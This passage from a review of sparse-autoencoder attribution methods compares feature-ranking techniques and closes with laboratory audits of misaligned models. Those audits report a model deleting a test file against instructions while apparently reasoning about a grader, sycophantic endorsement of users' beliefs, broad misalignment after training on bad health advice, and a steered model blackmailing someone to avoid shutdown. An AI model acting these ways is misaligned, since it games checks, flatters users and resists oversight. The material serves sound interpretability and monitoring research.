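F is the chosen output, uᵢₜ is the feature's coefficient on token t, and u′ᵢₜ is its value after the change. If a feature has a coefficient of 3 on one token and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient of F with respect to that coefficient is 0.4, removing the feature should change the output by (0 − 3) × 0.4 = −1.2. For removal, this estimate equals gradient times input with the sign reversed.

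Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use a version of this at OpenAI to find the features behind a particular answer. They score each feature on each token of the prompt by

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d).

Here d is the feature's direction, a contains the activations on that token, ā is their average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable, so a large positive δ means that resetting the activations along d to their average should make the answer less likely. To isolate a behaviour, they score two answers to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtract the second score from the first.

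They point out that the gradient alone finds features that could produce the answer, while multiplying the gradient by the activation difference finds those that probably did. However, their formula skips the SAE's encoder and feature directions overlap, so a feature can score high on a token where the SAE gives it a coefficient of zero.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the old and new values. It can miss an effect when the output has levelled off, although integrated gradients can help with this. It can also underrate features that have the same function as each other.

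First-order estimates can fail in a different way when the output to be explained is a feature of the next layer. Many SAEs keep only the features with the highest scores on each token and set the rest to zero. Suppose an SAE keeps two features and the top three score 5, 3 and 2.9. If a change upstream raises the third score to 3.1, that feature's coefficient jumps from 0 to 3.1 and the coefficient of the feature that scored 3 drops to 0. A first-order estimate that keeps the original selection predicts no change in either.

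Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of SAEs and found that removing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair, the usual estimate had a median error of 0.739, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. Adding the predicted changes to every feature's score and selecting again cut the error to 0.121.

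Although the corrected estimates predicted the features better, they predicted the model's output less accurately than the usual estimates on a test of subject-verb agreement. The features that entered or left the selection implied a larger change in the activations than actually occurred. An analyst who cares about the output should therefore check the estimates against the output rather than against other features.

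### What discovery scores identify

Researchers often look for features associated with a behaviour, then steer or remove those features to change the behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen tested in October 2026 whether these associations predict the effects of the interventions. They used GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1, with one SAE for each model. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer on eleven tasks, including naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers.

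The discovery scores included correlations, rank tests, differences between class averages and FDFI, a statistic that allows for dependence between features. To predict effects from associations, Guo and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to each feature's direction on the last token. They compared its predictions with the first-order estimate and with the results of steering or removing the features.

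In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Removing the feature that FDFI ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the second removal altered the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

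They also prove that a score computed only from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts can't, in general, determine an intervention's effect. As with perfectly correlated concepts, if two activations are always equal on ordinary prompts, those prompts can't show what would happen if an intervention changed only one.

The gap was large in practice. The table gives the median size of the first-order effect as a percentage of the probe's prediction, the share of removals for which each method predicted the right sign, and how often each method's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest steering effect.

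| Model | Effect as % of probe's prediction | Right sign: first-order / probe | Best feature ranked first: first-order / FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% / 21% | 4 / 1 of 6 tasks |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% / 22% | 4 / 0 of 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% / 17% | 4 / 0 of 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% / 35% | 4 / 2 of 4 |

Predictions of zero counted as wrong, so the probe's low scores for sign don't necessarily mean that it usually predicted the opposite sign. Its only input was the last token, so it predicted zero whenever a feature was active only on earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that averaged over all the tokens. These fixed most of that problem but still overestimated the effects.

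For small steering steps, the first-order estimate was almost exact. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly every feature. At five times that size, the error was more than half the estimate for most features. Steering experiments that push a feature far beyond its normal range therefore need to measure the effect directly.

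Guo and colleagues also used each method to choose up to ten features per task, then removed those features together on new prompts. The sets chosen by first-order effect changed the output more than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient for every model and task. On average, they also changed it more than FDFI's sets in three of the four models. These results are a good reason to choose features by their estimated effect before an intervention.

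### Why SHAP found additions but not removals

SHAP, a family of methods for calculating Shapley values, can also rank SAE features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP on sentences from film reviews, using GPT-2 Small and an SAE with 32,768 features. They trained probes to classify each sentence as positive or negative from its last token, and used SHAP to explain the probes. They then altered the features inside GPT-2 and measured its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

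SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed fairly well on a nonlinear probe, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their scores matched the effects of steering the language model, GPT-2, much less closely. Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP score had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of the steering effect, and their signs were not significantly correlated. The three methods can agree with each other because they all explain the same probe, even if none of them explains GPT-2.

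Averaging partly explains the result for signs. With a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score equals its weight times the difference between its average coefficients in the test and reference sentences. Both sets came from the same collection of reviews, so this difference, and therefore the score's sign, is mostly due to chance. The probe's raw weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with the signed effects was 0.41. SHAP scores for individual sentences did better on signs than the averages did, but the correlation among active features was still only about 0.1.

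Xie and Al-Moubayed next made edits for which they knew the expected direction of the effect. Some added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, and others deleted the only emotional word in a sentence. They tested whether SHAP could distinguish between features whose coefficients had changed and randomly chosen features, and whether its scores matched the effects of removing each feature.

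| Edit | AUC for finding changed features | Correlation with effects of removal | Preference moved as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause added | 0.792 | 0.54 | 70% |
| Word deleted | 0.520 | 0.25 | 77% |

SHAP was no better than guessing at finding the features that deleting a word had changed, although GPT-2's preference usually moved in the right direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

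A simpler possible reason is that the score reflects only what is in the sentence, so it can't be used to find what has gone missing. If deleting "brilliant" switches off a praise feature, that feature has a coefficient of zero in the edited sentence, and removing it changes nothing. SHAP also gives it a score near zero, because a rarely active feature has an average coefficient near zero.

The added clauses also came at the end of the sentence, close to the token whose activations the probes took as input, while the deleted words could be anywhere in the sentence. It would be fairer to compare adding a clause with deleting that same clause, because both edits would then change the same words in the same place.

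### One feature with many effects

Giving a feature a single importance score suggests that it does much the same thing wherever it is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026), using Gemma-2-2B and three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. They removed one feature at a time in up to 64 texts where it was active and recorded the change in every logit. If a feature has one consistent effect, the vectors of logit changes from different texts should point in nearly the same direction.

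The features studied fall into two groups. "Value-like" features relate to stored facts, such as which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features are active when the model carries out an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule. The table includes only features with enough data to analyse.

| Features | Number | One consistent direction | A few shared directions |
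|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |

Only 28 of almost 11,000 features had effects in one consistent direction. Most of the others either fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues looked for or had effects scattered in many directions. The counts depend on the thresholds they chose, but no reasonable change to those thresholds would make consistent features common.

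Features without a consistent effect can still matter a great deal. In one task, the model had to apply a labelling rule given in the prompt. Removing nine pointer-like features together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average.

The copying task shows why the direction varies. Suppose a feature adds 3 points to the logit of whichever word the model should copy. Removing it lowers the logit of "apple" by 3 in one prompt and the logit of "car" by 3 in another. These changes are at right angles, so the feature has no consistent direction. Its average importance for "apple" is 1.5, which would rise if "apple" were the correct word in a larger share of the prompts. Its importance for "the correct word" is 3 in both prompts.

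The finding therefore rules out a single importance score that covers every output, but a score can still be stable for an output defined relative to the prompt. Hoang and colleagues did not measure that stability, which an analyst can do by reporting both the average effect on the chosen output and how much it varies between prompts.

### How far the dictionary can be trusted

All these rankings depend on the SAE, which only approximates the model's activations. When Guo and colleagues alter a feature, they add back the part that the SAE misses, unchanged. In their comparison of directions, Hoang and colleagues leave that part out and compare two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without. This comparison isolates the feature's effect but relies on a good reconstruction.

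Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a way to check this. Their certificate, published in June 2026, puts an upper limit on the original model's average loss using the SAE's reconstruction:

R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη.

R(M) is the original model's loss, and R(h) is the loss with the reconstruction in its place, using only features that were active in a calibration sample. ε is the average gap between the two losses that results from reconstruction. η is the share of new texts that need a feature missing from the calibration sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The full certificate also adds allowances for the limited number of test texts. The certificate counts as informative if the limit is below the loss from guessing tokens at random.

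The certificate is meant to test the SAE, since the original model's loss is easy to measure directly. The results for Llama-3-8B varied greatly by layer. The original model's loss was 5.3 bits, compared with 17.0 bits for random guessing.

| Layer | Loss with reconstruction (bits) | Same top next token as the original | Informative with enough data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | No |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | No |
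| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | Yes |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | Yes |

In the early layers, the model barely functioned with the reconstruction, so rankings computed from it there would provide little information about the original. Later layers reconstructed better and magnified errors less. The layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 largest coefficients per token, whether or not the SAE normally does so, so an SAE's usual reconstruction may be better than the one they measured.

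A dictionary can pass the test even if its reconstruction is poor. At layer 20, the certificate was informative although the reconstruction changed the model's top choice almost two-thirds of the time. The certificate also applies to the dictionary as a whole, so it can't show that any one feature has the right label.

Even in a good dictionary, a feature can miss instances of its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, an automated test rated 1,347 features as highly interpretable. Of these, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

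The quality of the generated texts did not explain the failures. People rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. The study covered only features that appear fairly often and stay active on short extracts, so it doesn't show how sensitive rarer or more complex features are.

Low sensitivity makes a concept look less important than it is. Suppose a feature labelled "mathematics" is active on 60% of mathematical texts, and removing it there lowers a logit by 2, so its average effect over all mathematical texts is 1.2. The concept may matter just as much in the other 40%, where a narrower feature such as "algebra" is active instead. Researchers call this replacement absorption. A larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem, since average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features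 but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

Different SAEs for the same layer can also give different lists. Hoang and colleagues used the same procedure to pick out features for a city's country in three SAEs of equal size, and it selected 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 features. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the same conversations, one working token by token and the other averaging each turn. For one prompt, the most active features in the token-by-token SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the top feature in the other concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

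Some differences come only from the random starting point of training. Li trained several SAEs on the same model and tried to transfer a map of feature effects from one to another. Much of the map was lost when each SAE kept only its own selected features, and the lost part belonged to features just below the cutoff. Two SAEs may therefore contain similar features but differ in which ones are active. An analyst can repeat a ranking with a second SAE and check whether features with the same meaning still rank highest.

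Comparing a trained SAE with a random one is a harder test. Hoang and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues, who found that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values performed about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing and predicting labels. Doing well on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's features are meaningful.

### Feature rankings in laboratory audits

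OpenAI and Anthropic have both used SAE features to investigate unwanted behaviour in their own models. They have validated some findings much more thoroughly than others.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then became more broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, ranked an SAE's features by the first-order estimate and took the top 100. To check each feature, they suppressed it in the misaligned model or strengthened it in a separate, well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. They also measured the typical effect of steering random features.

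More of these features changed the behaviour than of the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second case, in which a model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs inappropriately. One feature, which the researchers called "provocative", came first in both rankings. Steering with it also had the strongest effect, increasing misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%.

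This is good evidence that the feature can produce both behaviours, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed to the original bad answers, because strengthening a feature can create a behaviour that normally has another cause. The comparison between rankings also changed two things at once, since one ranking compared answers from a single model and the other compared two models.

Ranking features by activation can still lead to useful ones if researchers test them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked for the features whose activations fell most after a model was trained on bad advice. Several of these related to helpful assistants, and the paper reports that they had a causal link to aligned behaviour.

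Anthropic tried SAE features as one of several interpretability tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card it published in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, two months later, the company used features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking to monitor samples of training transcripts, according to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that model's system card. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, adds that the company used gradients to identify causally important features.

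The Anthropic system card for Mythos Preview also describes the model deleting a test file after being told not to modify test files. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion. Another tool, which translates activations into sentences, suggested that the model was considering how a grader would react, though the model never mentioned grading in its text. Anthropic says it did not test whether this hidden awareness affected what the model did.

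The company found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader and suspects the SAE was too small to learn one. Without such a feature, no ranking of the SAE's features could have put the concept first, however accurate the scores were.

Anthropic did intervene on a related concept, the model's awareness that it is being tested, using directions from pairs of contrasting prompts instead of SAE features. Suppressing these directions in an early version of the model moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. Suppressing control directions from unrelated pairs of sentences had smaller or insignificant effects.

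Goel and colleagues describe a more direct test, from May 2026, of SAE-like features. They had found several similarly labeled features related to desperation and wanted to know which could lead Claude Haiku 4.5 to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Only one connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Strengthening that one feature made the model blackmail someone, but strengthening any of the others did not.
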